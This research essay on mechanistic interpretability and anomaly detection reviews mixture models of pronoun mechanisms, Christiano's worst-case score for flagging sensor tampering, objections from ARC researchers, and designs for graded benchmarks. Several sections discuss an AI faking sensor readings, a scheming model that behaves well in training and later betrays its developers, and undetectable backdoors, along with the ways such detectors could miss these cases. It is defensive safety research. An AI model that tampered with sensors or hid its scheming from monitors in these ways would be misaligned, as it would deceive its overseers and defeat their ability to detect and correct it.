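In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar equation to a task that models often get wrong. In a typical prompt, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they", the second refers to a customer as "she", and the third is about the technician, with a blank for the pronoun. The right answer is "they". A model might get it by linking the technician with the pronoun in the first sentence, which the researchers call group binding. It might instead repeat the most recent pronoun, "she" (recency), or choose the one it associates with technicians, "he" (stereotype).

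The researchers tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In six of the models, they used distributed alignment search to look for each mechanism and found directions for all three. The directions for recency were distinct, but those for group binding and stereotype behaved so similarly when the researchers exchanged them that they look like one overlapping part of the network.

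A study of attention heads gave a matching result. In most of the six models, a few heads copied the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, which would serve both group binding and stereotype. Copying recent pronouns was mostly spread over many heads. In Qwen-7B, however, switching off one head identified with recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test prompts, while switching off a random head had little effect. The network can be described as having either three mechanisms or two routes that serve three purposes, so this is another case in which the list of mechanisms is not unique.

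To fit the mixture, Trinley and colleagues copied the whole state of a chosen layer from one prompt to another and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They gave each pronoun a the score

score(a) = w_G · 1{a = g} + w_R[r] · 1{a = r} + w_S[s] · 1{a = s}

where g, r and s are the pronouns favoured by group binding, recency and stereotype. Group binding has one weight, while recency and stereotype each have three, one per pronoun. On the example about the technician, "they" gets w_G, "she" gets w_R[she] and "he" gets w_S[he].

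With all three terms, the similarity between predicted and actual distributions ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 across models. The paper's abstract describes this as accounting for 91–99.5% of model behaviour.

### What a similarity of 0.9 means

Those percentages are easy to misread as the proportion of answers that the mixture predicts correctly. Both teams in fact use the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which measures how close two probability distributions are. For distributions p and q with average m,

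similarity = 1 − [H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)]

where H is entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 55% and "she" 45%, and the mixture predicts 45% and 55%. The similarity is 0.993, although the more likely pronoun is different. If the model gives "he" 100% and the mixture gives it 60%, "he" is the more likely pronoun in both, but the similarity is only 0.76. A mixture could therefore score above 0.99 and get the model's more likely pronoun wrong every time, or score below 0.8 and get it right every time.

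The scale also needs a reference point, because the score of a uniform guess depends on the model's answers. If a model gives the three pronouns 60%, 20% and 20%, a guess of one third each has a similarity of 0.95. If the model is certain of one pronoun, the same guess scores 0.54. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the score of a uniform guess, which makes their 0.95 informative. Trinley and colleagues do not, so it is hard to say how much of their 0.915 to 0.995 reflects the three mechanisms rather than what a uniform guess would score.

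They do report what happens when they leave terms out. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Terms left out | Llama-8B | OLMo-13B | OLMo-32B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | 0.953 | 0.991 | 0.915 |
| Group binding | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.915 |
| Recency | 0.972 | 0.928 | 0.988 | 0.871 |
| Stereotype | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.987 | 0.859 |
| Group binding and recency | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.984 | 0.870 |
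| Group binding and stereotype | 0.966 | 0.946 | 0.985 | 0.856 |
| Recency and stereotype | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.980 | 0.700 |

For OLMo-32B, each of the three terms alone gives a similarity of at least 0.980, so the similarity is of little use for distinguishing between explanations.

### Redundancy between the terms

In Qwen-7B, leaving out the recency term lowers the similarity by 0.044, and leaving out the stereotype term lowers it by 0.056. Leaving out both lowers it by 0.215, more than twice the sum of the separate losses. The two terms are therefore redundant by the interaction measure used earlier for pairs of components. In Llama-8B, removing any one term changes the similarity by 0.004 or less, but removing group binding and recency together lowers it by 0.038.

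As with the arithmetic rules and the hint, a plain sum can produce this redundancy without anything like an OR gate inside the network. In an invented example, recency and stereotype each add 3 to the score of "he", group binding adds 1 to "they", and "she" gets nothing. The probability of "he" is 99.1%. Removing either recency or stereotype lowers it to 84.4%, and removing both lowers it to 21.2%. The separate losses add up to 29 percentage points, while the joint loss is 78.

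Trinley and colleagues do not say whether they refitted the remaining weights each time they removed a term, so a small published loss could mean two things. If they refitted the weights, it means that the remaining terms can imitate the missing one on these data. If they didn't, it means that the missing term had little effect compared with the others, as in the invented case.

Their results for OLMo-13B suggest that the weights were not refitted for each combination of terms. Group binding alone scores 0.959, but adding stereotype lowers the score to 0.928, and adding recency instead lowers it to 0.931. A properly refitted pair could always match the single term by setting the extra weights to zero. The results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest the same. On questions about the first item, their lexical term alone scored 0.12, well below the 0.44 of a uniform guess. A refitted term could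 have matched the uniform guess with weights of zero.

The full mixture for OLMo-13B scores lower than the mixture without group binding (0.953 against 0.975). Refitting does not explain this, because the full mixture could also have set the group-binding weight to zero. Either the fitting procedure stopped before it reached the best weights, or the scores come from different data than the fit. Trinley and colleagues conclude that group binding can add noise, but the fit is the more likely source of the problem.

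Gemma-9B's behaviour on ordinary prompts is a further reason to doubt that group binding matters as little as the weights imply. Leaving group binding out lowers the similarity only from 0.958 to 0.957. Yet on ordinary prompts with one distracting sentence, the model chooses the right pronoun 80.4% of the time, and 81.1% when the right pronoun is "they". Recency can't explain this, because the distracting sentence always contains a different pronoun. Stereotype can't either, because without context the model never prefers "they" for any of the 60 occupations. The model is also too accurate on "he" and "she" for a general preference for "they" to explain the results. Of the three candidate mechanisms, only group binding fits. The weights come from runs in which the researchers had replaced a layer's state, and here they seem to be a poor guide to how the model behaves without that intervention.

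### Weights describe a set of inputs

The pronoun equation uses only g, r and s, so it makes the same prediction for every prompt with the same three pronouns. Its fitted weights are averages across prompts, so if one prompt about a technician depends mostly on recency and another mostly on stereotype, the weights won't describe either one. A Shapley value, by contrast, is calculated for a particular run.

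The average also depends on which inputs the researchers include. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one became stronger but less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Weights fitted on short texts would therefore misdescribe the model's behaviour on long ones.

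In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied how language models come to output either a fact learned in training or a false statement from the prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the work with other models and prompts in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found the same sensitivity. When the prompt no longer repeated the false statement word for word, the logit of the false answer fell markedly. Ablating attention heads, as the original study did, did not work for subjects that were rare in its dataset, and the effect also varied with the model and the task.

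### A mixture contains only the candidates on the list

Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some other single mechanism might fit as well as their three do, though they expect it would be harder to interpret. Their equation may also be missing a term for a general preference for "they", whatever the occupation or the last pronoun. Such a preference would explain why, with a distracting sentence, Llama-8B is right on 97.0% of prompts whose answer is "they", but on only 33.3% for "he" and 24.4% for "she".

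In other models, another term in the equation can absorb such a preference. To find a model's stereotypes, the researchers recorded which pronoun it prefers for each occupation when there is no context. For Qwen-7B and OLMo-1B, this was "he" for practically every occupation, so the stereotype term adds the same amount to "he" on nearly all prompts, almost regardless of occupation. The apparent redundancy between recency and occupational stereotypes in Qwen-7B may therefore be redundancy between recency and a general preference for "he".

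Leaving out a mechanism is more serious when it is the one a safety test should find. Suppose a mixture of ordinary mechanisms predicts a model's behaviour perfectly, except on the 1% of prompts where a backdoor takes over and the prediction is completely wrong. The average similarity is still 0.99, higher than for eight of the ten models in the pronoun study. Researchers would have to look at the worst predictions one by one to notice that anything was missing.

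### Most of the data come from disagreement

Researchers learn the weights from cases built so that the candidate mechanisms favour different answers, but an answer is hard to label when the mechanisms favour the same one. Whenever two mechanisms favour the same pronoun, the equation adds their weights, so any pair of weights with the same sum gives the same prediction.

The pronoun study runs into this problem directly. It uses three sets of prompt pairs, and in each set two of the mechanisms favour the same pronoun in the prompt that supplies the copied state. To simplify, suppose that each mechanism has a single weight and that the copied state determines all three preferences except where the set is designed to keep them apart. One set then shows the lead of group binding and recency over stereotype, and another the lead of group binding and stereotype over recency:

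lead₁ = w_G + w_R − w_S

lead₂ = w_G + w_S − w_R

Adding the two gives 2w_G, so the data determine the weight of group binding, but only if a mechanism contributes the same amount whether or not another one produces the same answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this is not always so. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical contribution grew and the positional one shrank. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the reflexive one suppressed the lexical one. Their equation has no terms for these effects. It still fits well on average, because the mechanisms point to three different groups in 6,840 of the 8,000 combinations and to the same group in only 20.

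In ordinary use, those proportions are reversed. When a model answers "tea" to the question about Tim without any swapping, all three mechanisms lead to the same pair. In separate tests, the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, and the model consistently gave the answer those two agreed on. This shows that agreement makes the answer reliable, but not how much each mechanism contributed.

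The weights can still help someone label such an answer, since they indicate which mechanisms are worth testing. To find out what happened on the question about Tim, researchers would have to intervene on that run, for instance by replacing only the pointer to "tea" and leaving the positional and lexical information in place. They would first need a way to separate the three, because the state copied in these experiments carries them all together.

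## How does a worst-case score avoid naming a single mechanism?

A safety team may only need to show that mechanisms which are almost certainly harmless account for most of an answer, without knowing how much each mechanism contributed. In the appendix to his 2022 post for ARC, Christiano proposed a score meant to do this even when an explanation contains a thousand heuristics and nobody knows which are harmful.

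### Leaving out the rarest reasons

Christiano considers an effect that is common on the trusted set, such as the prediction that the diamond will appear on camera. He assumes that researchers can break their explanation of the effect into separate reasons, which for a neural network would be mechanisms. In the simplest case the reasons don't overlap, and reason k produces the effect with probability p_k on the trusted set.

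The explanation may include bad reasons as well as good ones. Even if nobody tampered with a sensor in any trusted example, tampering may have had some small probability of occurring, so a full explanation could mention it. Researchers can't tell which reasons are bad. But if they prepared the trusted set carefully, they may be confident that the bad reasons together produce no more than a small fraction ε of the effect. Christiano calls a set of reasons S plausibly good if it explains the rest:

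sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) × sum of p_k over all reasons

Each such set is a candidate for the complete list of good reasons. For a new input x, let r_k(x) be the share of the effect that comes from reason k, with the shares adding up to 1. The score is the worst case over the candidates:

score(x) = smallest sum of r_k(x) over S, for any plausibly good set S

If the researchers are right about ε, the true set of good reasons is one of the candidates, so good reasons account for at least score(x) of the effect. When the score is low, Christiano would assume that the diamond appears safe for abnormal reasons and would reject the plan.

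Suppose an explanation has three reasons, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.90, 0.0995 and 0.0005, and ε is 0.001. A plausibly good set must explain at least 0.999 of the effect. The set of all three reasons does, and so does the set of A and B, which explains 0.9995. Any set missing A or B explains at most 0.9005, so C is the only reason that can be left out.

| Where the effect comes from on the new input | Explained by A, B and C | Explained by A and B | Score |
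|---|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 40% B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% A, 40% C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100% C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A might be that nobody tried to steal the diamond, B that a lock stopped a thief, and C that the camera replayed old footage. The scores would be the same if C were harmless, because they depend only on the shares and on how common each reason is on the trusted set. A score of 0.6 means that good reasons account for at least 60% of the effect, while the other 40% may come from good or bad reasons.

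ε limits the total p_k of the reasons that can be left out. Leaving out reason k uses p_k of that limit and lowers the score by r_k(x), so the worst-case set tends to omit reasons that contribute much more to this input than they usually do. If ε were 0.0004, it would be too small to leave out C, and even an input that depended entirely on C would score 1. An ε of 0.1 would be large enough to leave out B, so an input that depended entirely on B would score 0. Choosing ε requires judging how clean the trusted set is.

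### Overdetermination returns in the shares

Computing the score doesn't require picking one mechanism, but it does require dividing credit among them, and different rules can give different shares when mechanisms duplicate each other. Suppose that A and C are both active on an input and that either would have been enough alone. If researchers credit a set with whatever it could have produced by itself, A and B together get credit for the whole effect, and the score is 1. If they use Shapley values, A and C get half each, and the score is 0.5. If they credit a set only with what would be lost without it, A and B get nothing, because C would still have produced the effect, and the score is 0.

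Christiano's simplest case assumes that reasons never overlap, so each input has exactly one reason and every score is 0 or 1. He says real explanations won't separate so neatly. He hopes to apply the same idea to them by taking the smallest effect that any plausibly good part of the explanation accounts for. This general version still needs a rule for how much of an effect a part explains.

Taking the lowest score under any reasonable rule would fit the spirit of a worst-case method. For overdetermined answers, this would mean calling an output anomalous whenever an unusual mechanism was active and sufficient, which is the same convention that a two-way label needs.

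Preemption makes the choice of rule matter more. Suppose the camera replays old footage on a night when nobody comes near the vault. The footage produces the picture, but live images would have looked the same. If researchers credit A with what it could have produced, the score is 1 and the tampering goes undetected. If they credit A only with what it actually produced, the score is 0.

### When harmless reasons are rare

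Christiano warns that the score can also raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. In his example, a model predicts a stable diamond using a billion equally important types of object permanence, and ε is one billionth. Each type is then rare enough that a plausibly good set can omit it. If the diamond appears safe because of type 79927168, which such a set can leave out, the input looks as suspicious as sensor tampering.

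He describes false alarms on familiar inputs as mild and manageable. That seems too optimistic for this example if each input depends on a single type, because the same argument applies to all billion types and every ordinary input scores 0. The score works much better if many types act together, because an input that depends equally on a thousand of them still scores 0.999 after the worst one is left out. The many-rule arithmetic in Llama3-8B, which makes it hard to name one mechanism, is therefore less of a problem for this score than a model that uses one rule at a time.

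Christiano suggests two remedies. One is a smaller ε, which requires a cleaner trusted set. The other is to have the AI propose a distribution of plans whose reasons occur in roughly their usual proportions. Leaving out one type of object permanence would then remove only a billionth of the combined effect, but a batch of plans that all relied on tampering would still score 0.

Mark Xu gave a more reassuring estimate in his interview with Filan (2023). If new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set, he argued, researchers can flag everything they have not seen before and expect a false-alarm rate of about one over the size of that set. Anything much more common would already have appeared. This works for a single mechanism. If it has probability p and the trusted set has N inputs, the probability that it is missing from the set and then appears on the next input is

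p(1 − p)^N

which is never more than about 1/(2.7N). But the probabilities add up when there are many rare mechanisms. With a billion equally likely types and a million trusted inputs, 99.9% of new inputs would depend on a type that the set does not contain.

Filan raised a similar worry with the example of an AI journalist covering an attempted coup in Russia, an event unlike anything in its first million samples. Xu answered that the journalist could still report as usual on what its cameras showed, and that only a change such as making things up should count as a new mechanism. His estimate therefore depends on describing mechanisms broadly enough for the trusted set to cover nearly all of them.

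### How finely to divide the reasons

In the three-reason example, the score depends on how the explanation divides the reasons. If someone splits A into 1,000 equally common parts, each covering a different group of inputs, then each part has a probability of 0.0009, which fits within the budget of 0.001. An input that depended entirely on A used to score 1, but now a plausibly good set can omit the one part that covers it, so it scores 0. Merging reasons has the opposite effect. If the explanation treats A and C as one reason with a probability of 0.9005, no plausibly good set can omit it, and tampering scores 1.

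Christiano recognises the first danger and writes that choosing a set of reasons has to resemble picking terms from a sum. If researchers could instead train a classifier to mark individual cases as good or bad, they could always find a set that explains almost all of the trusted examples but not the new one, so every input would fail the test.

A worst-case score doesn't require researchers to choose one mechanism per output, but it still requires a list of mechanisms. Parameter decomposition could in principle supply that list, but the researcher's settings can affect how it divides the mechanisms.

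### Good plans without a precedent

Christiano considers false alarms more serious when the AI faces a situation that the trusted set doesn't cover. He lists three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, the AI stops a robber with a clever defence, or someone tampers with the sensors to fake the image. A plausibly good trusted set can omit both robberies and tampering, in which case the defence is as unfamiliar as the tampering and gets the same score.

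Small changes in the world could cause similar trouble. Xu would catch the model that waits for day 50 by flagging any internal check whose result never varied in training. But he notes that dates in 2024 would also be new to a model trained only on dates before 2023.

Christiano still thinks the approach is worthwhile. A system limited to familiar mechanisms could outperform people in many tasks. When the concern is strategic deception, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for human review. He also suggests a way to distinguish the defence from the tampering.

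He sees no solution with only one sensor, because the "normal reason" for its reading could refer to any point on the causal path leading to it. He therefore adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night or after a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, but after tampering they agree because the robber interfered with both. The causal histories of the two readings meet at "the diamond is safe" in the first two situations, but not in the third.

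To use this, Christiano breaks the explanation into links between causes and effects and considers sets of links that satisfy two requirements:

- They explain at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set.
- They explain each sensor's reading on the new input, taken separately.

The score is the smallest amount of the agreement on the new input that any such set explains.

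If the AI has defended the diamond, a set of links can explain the separate readings only by including the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. To explain the sensors' agreement on the trusted set, it also has to include the link from the diamond's safety to that agreement. These links also explain the agreement on the new input, so the plan gets a high score. If a robber has tampered with the sensors, a set of links can include those from the tampering to the camera and to the plate but leave out the one from the tampering to their agreement, so the agreement remains unexplained and the score is low.

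This approach depends on whether we can explain two sensor readings without also explaining why they match. Christiano thought this was plausible for simple explanations that track statistics such as the covariance between the sensors, but he had mostly set the idea aside until ARC knew more precisely how its explanations would work.

### Objections from inside ARC

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that these problems can be solved. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and an AI that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this defense as the usual reason for the diamond's safety while counting tampering as unusual. His former colleagues agreed that such extreme cases would cause false alarms. Matolcsi expected false alarms constantly, even when a robber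 brought a different type of drill. But he wondered whether they really disagreed, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

By then ARC had a related proposal, and Matolcsi considers the two-sensor idea a precursor to it. Half-finished tampering tends to leave contradictory evidence, so a detector could delete various subsets of a plan's actions and look for contradictory predictions. If we delete half the actions from an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but the cameras will agree that it is gone. But if we do the same to a plan to tamper with two cameras, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault.

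Matolcsi calls this clever but has several doubts. Trying every subset takes exponential time, though he expects a more efficient search could be found. An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, and carrying out half of the hiring plan might produce either complete tampering or none. An honest AI could also fail the test. If a robber attacks both cameras and the AI defends both, deleting half of the defence leaves one camera exposed, and the predictions contradict each other. ARC had no solution to this last problem.

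Deleting parts of the explanation instead of the actions might handle the case of the hired tamperers, since the explanation would mention what they did to each camera. But Matolcsi does not see how this would work in general. An honest defence also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea whether the predictions would remain coherent without them. He adds that he may have misunderstood the proposal.

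Matolcsi's objection about scheming, which Filan had also put to Xu, applies to the plausibly-good-set score. A model that always does whatever best serves its long-term power betrays its developers for the same reason that it behaved well in training. If the explanation lists the pursuit of power as one reason, that reason accounts for the whole trusted set, so every plausibly good set must include it and the betrayal scores 1. Christiano hoped that a finer description would distinguish the betrayal from the good behavior in training. In training, the model's decision to answer honestly stays fixed while its answers vary with its beliefs about the world, whereas in a betrayal its answers vary with its strategy. Matolcsi replies that a description fine enough to catch this difference may also flag many harmless novelties, and he never understood why ARC believed that a suitable boundary had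 to exist.

ARC often worked on an easier problem in which the label has a definite meaning. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one perform the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. Overdetermination isn't a problem here, because an unusual mechanism that leads to the trusted answer doesn't count as an anomaly. The detector has to be about as fast as the untrusted model, so it can't run the slow one. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this easier problem, because a strong chess network may often choose the same move as a program that searches every possible continuation, but he can't imagine finding parts of the network that correspond to steps of the search.

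### Can different mechanisms always be told apart?

Even a perfect list of mechanisms would be of little use if nobody could efficiently work out which of them were active. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether this could happen, using a test for prime numbers as its main example. To apply the Fermat test to a number n, choose a random number a smaller than n and check whether

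aⁿ = a (mod n)

where "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n matters. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for all of them.

The smallest composite number that passes the Fermat test for every a is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number n without repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets it by coincidence, since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. A "pass" can therefore arise in two different ways, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

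In ARC's analogy, passing the test stands for reassuring sensor readings, being prime stands for people actually being safe, and being a Carmichael number stands for tampering. Almost every random number that passes is prime. But if someone uses the test to search for a large prime with a further property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. An AI that searches for plans with good predicted readings could likewise end up with one that involves tampering.

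Better tests, such as Rabin–Miller, can distinguish primes from composites like 561 by also checking smaller powers of a. With a = 2 and n = 561, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. This means 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If n were prime, only numbers with a remainder of 1 or −1 would have a square that leaves 1, so 561 is not prime.

The example shows that a method for telling two mechanisms apart can exist without being easy to find. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they had a robust alternative, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive one from the other automatically. ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known method could efficiently distinguish. Still, Christiano put only about a 20% chance on some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" being both true and enough to rule out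 sensor tampering.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* separates two conjectures. The first is that researchers can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones. The second is that they can efficiently find a discriminator, a procedure that makes this distinction whether or not it explains the actions. If the second is false, no model could learn to reproduce the correct labels on new inputs, even if every training example were labelled perfectly. A benchmark could then have the correct mechanism labelled on every input and still be a task that no efficient detector can do.

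The cryptographic result on backdoors shows how this can happen when an attacker disguises a program. Someone who knows the trigger can recognise it at once, but a defender who sees only the finished program can't find it. Mike Winer's 2026 overview of ARC's research cites this kind of disguise as the reason to monitor training. ARC hopes to record each structure as training adds it to the weights, rather than having to recover it from the finished model.

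If some mechanisms are indistinguishable, ARC expects most other approaches to alignment, including interpretability, to face the same obstacle. It lists a few alternatives. Developers could install so many well-protected sensors that tampering becomes harder than doing the task. ARC is wary of relying on this alone, because the most capable systems might still be trying to defeat the sensors. Developers could also make accidental tampering very unlikely and look for signs that a system is deliberately planning it. Or they might find a definition of knowledge under which a capable system always "knows" that it is tampering, and then build a detector for that knowledge.

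### What ARC has worked on since

In 2025 ARC moved to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as estimating a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time would. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition separately would take about three million in total.

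This work estimates how often something happens across a whole distribution of inputs, so nobody has to decide which mechanism produced a particular output. The post mentions anomaly detection only in passing, as another use for such estimates. Its results were also for networks very different from language models. ARC believed it had matched sampling on networks with random weights and had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which training changed only the second layer.

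Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. He writes that he can't begin to say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, and he believes a working version would solve both strategic deception and the exploitation of flawed reward signals. In *MAD Agenda*, a researcher outside ARC writing as awestover proposes some concrete mathematical conjectures and says that proving or refuting them would be progress.

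In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC is betting that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that researchers can find explanations for neural networks with reasonable resources. He thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still believes that explanations would let developers train models according to the causes of good-looking results as well as the results themselves. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding explanations to be the main difficulty. Without an explanation, researchers lack the reasons and shares they need to compute his score.

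## What would a graded or multi-label benchmark look like?

Researchers who build a network themselves can choose which mechanisms it contains. They can then test detectors on answers with more than one cause, without waiting for a general method of explaining trained models. But they still have to decide what to record as the correct result for such an answer.

Existing tests of anomaly detectors use only two labels, "normal" and "anomalous". Some interpretability benchmarks record which components belong to a circuit or what each component does, but this describes the network rather than its answer to a particular input. The four label formats compared here combine published measurements, but nobody appears to have published any of them as a benchmark for anomaly detectors.

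### Four labels for one answer

Suppose a prompt contains "226 − 68 =" and the user's hint that the answer is 158. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the arithmetic rules and the hint each add 3 logits to 158's lead over 157, and the rest of the model subtracts 1. 158 then leads by 5. If a researcher removes either the rules or the hint, 158 still leads by 2, so the answer is overdetermined. The benchmark also lists a third mechanism, a memorised answer, which is inactive on this prompt.

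| Format | Label for this answer |
|---|---|
| Set of active mechanisms | rules and hint |
| Shares | rules 1/2, hint 1/2, memorised answer 0 |
| Removal record | 158 survives every single removal, but removing rules and hint together gives 157 |
| Two-way label with a third value | undetermined |

The set shows that the hint was active, which a label of "normal" would hide. In a network with built-in mechanisms, researchers can tell from one run which mechanisms were active if they know where each one is and have chosen a threshold for "active". But the set doesn't show how much each mechanism contributed or whether it was enough on its own. The label would be the same if the model had needed both the rules and the hint.

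Shares show how much each mechanism contributed, but they depend on the sharing rule and the baseline. Shapley values give two mechanisms 1/2 each whether either alone would have produced the output or both were necessary. Calculating these values exactly takes one run for each combination of mechanisms, which is 8 runs for three mechanisms and 1,024 for ten.

A removal record contains the result of removing each mechanism and each pair of mechanisms. For three mechanisms, this takes six runs in addition to the normal one. The record shows that the rules and the hint are redundant with each other, and one more run with all three mechanisms off would complete the data needed to calculate Shapley values. This seems the best format to store when the list of mechanisms is short, because other researchers can calculate shares from it by whichever method they prefer.

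The record has two gaps. If three mechanisms are each sufficient, the answer survives the removal of any one or two of them. The record also doesn't show whether the hint was active or an idle backup, so it should include each mechanism's activation in the normal run.

Recording every pair takes a lot of computation when the list consists of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. Even a complete record of pairs could miss backups in the John-and-Mary task, because three main name movers help produce the name and removing a pair leaves at least one of them in place. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three reduces the right name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' separate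 effects.

Gong and colleagues instead remove the main heads as a group and look for components that become more important:

growth(u) = effect of removing u after the main heads − effect of removing u alone

This requires two runs for each of the other 141 heads and two shared runs, or 284 in total. Ranking heads by their growth identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. The researchers also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully idle backup from an irrelevant component. Their method takes much less computation than testing every pair, but it requires knowing the main heads first.

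The simplest change is to add a third label, "undetermined", to "normal" and "anomalous". Existing scores would still work on the inputs labelled normal or anomalous, and no input would have to be forced into either category. Pîslar and colleagues similarly use a trivial model for inputs that their hypotheses don't explain. However, overdetermined answers and answers whose cause the researchers couldn't identify need separate labels. The benchmark should also report how many inputs have each label, because its makers could otherwise improve their results by excluding difficult inputs from the test.

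### Scoring a detector against graded labels

When the label is a set, precision is the fraction of reported mechanisms that were active, and recall is the fraction of active mechanisms that the detector reported. Both should be calculated separately for each mechanism. Suppose the arithmetic rules are active on all 100 inputs in a test and the hint is active on 20. A detector that always reports the rules and never the hint has an overall precision of 1 and an overall recall of 100/120, or 0.83, but its recall for the hint is 0.

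Precision is also informative when the mechanism of interest is rare. Gong and colleagues looked for 8 backups among 141 heads, so a few irrelevant heads near the top of the ranking could lower precision considerably while barely changing the AUROC. Their average precision, which summarises precision across the ranking, was 0.557, much lower than their AUROC of 0.941.

Some detectors give a probability that each mechanism was active. The Brier score, originally devised for weather forecasts, is the average of

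(p − y)²

where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the mechanism was active and 0 if it was not. Lower is better. For the prompt with the hint, suppose a detector gives the rules a probability of 0.9, the hint 0.6 and the memorised answer 0.2. Its score is

(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2²)/3 = 0.07

while reporting 0.5 for everything would score 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a detector can't improve its expected score by reporting a probability other than the one it has estimated. If a mechanism is active with probability q, the expected score for reporting p is

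q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q.

Shares are not probabilities, so they need a different score, such as the average absolute error. If a detector gives the rules 0.8 and the hint 0.2 when the correct shares are 1/2 each, the error for each is 0.3. But a detector can get a perfect score on shares and still be wrong about which mechanisms were active. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to only the rules being active and 0.5 to only the hint being active. Its estimate of each share is then 1/2, which is correct, but its probability that the hint was active is 0.5 instead of 1, and the Brier score would penalize that error.

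If a benchmark includes removal records, the detector could instead predict the probability that removing each mechanism changes the answer. The Brier score applies here too, because the answer either changes or it doesn't. Researchers then don't need to choose a sharing rule, although the results still depend on how they switched the mechanisms off.

Whatever the format, agreement and disagreement inputs need separate results. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs are disagreement inputs, on which a detector has a Brier score of 0.02, and the other 100 are agreement inputs, on which it scores 0.30. The overall score is

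0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048

which looks good, even though the detector would have done better on the agreement inputs by always reporting 0.5.

### Disagreement among annotators is not a causal share

Machine-learning researchers already use graded labels for data that people interpret differently. If seven of ten annotators think a blurred photo shows a dog and three think it shows a wolf, a dataset can record 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for wolf instead of just "dog". These soft labels let a classifier learn which photos are ambiguous, and researchers can compare its predictions with the distribution of votes.

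The same scoring methods could be useful for mechanisms, but votes do not measure causal contributions. If three of ten researchers attribute an answer to the hint, the hint may have supplied all of the answer's lead or none of it. The fraction of votes depends on who voted and what evidence they had. If all ten saw a complete removal record and used the same sharing rule, they should agree, but the answer would still be overdetermined.

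Replacing the annotators with repeated runs of a circuit search would not help, because how often a head appears in the circuits can depend on the search order. In the toy OR gate from Chen and colleagues, a sequential search keeps only the head it examines last. If it examines each of the two heads last in half of the runs, each appears in half of the circuits, which happens to match the Shapley values. If it examines the second head last in nine runs out of ten, that head appears in 90% of the circuits and the first in 10%, although the network is the same.

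*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes three reasons circuits found for the same task can differ. The search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may work equally well, or the model may have several independent pathways. Only independent pathways would justify labelling an output with several mechanisms. Instability in the search should be included in the estimate of measurement error.

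### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can get labels that do not depend on a circuit search by starting with a program and turning it into a network. Tracr does this for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. It sets the network's weights without training, so the transformer carries out the program by construction.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that these networks differ from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. A detector could do well on them and fail on a network in which mechanisms share neurons.

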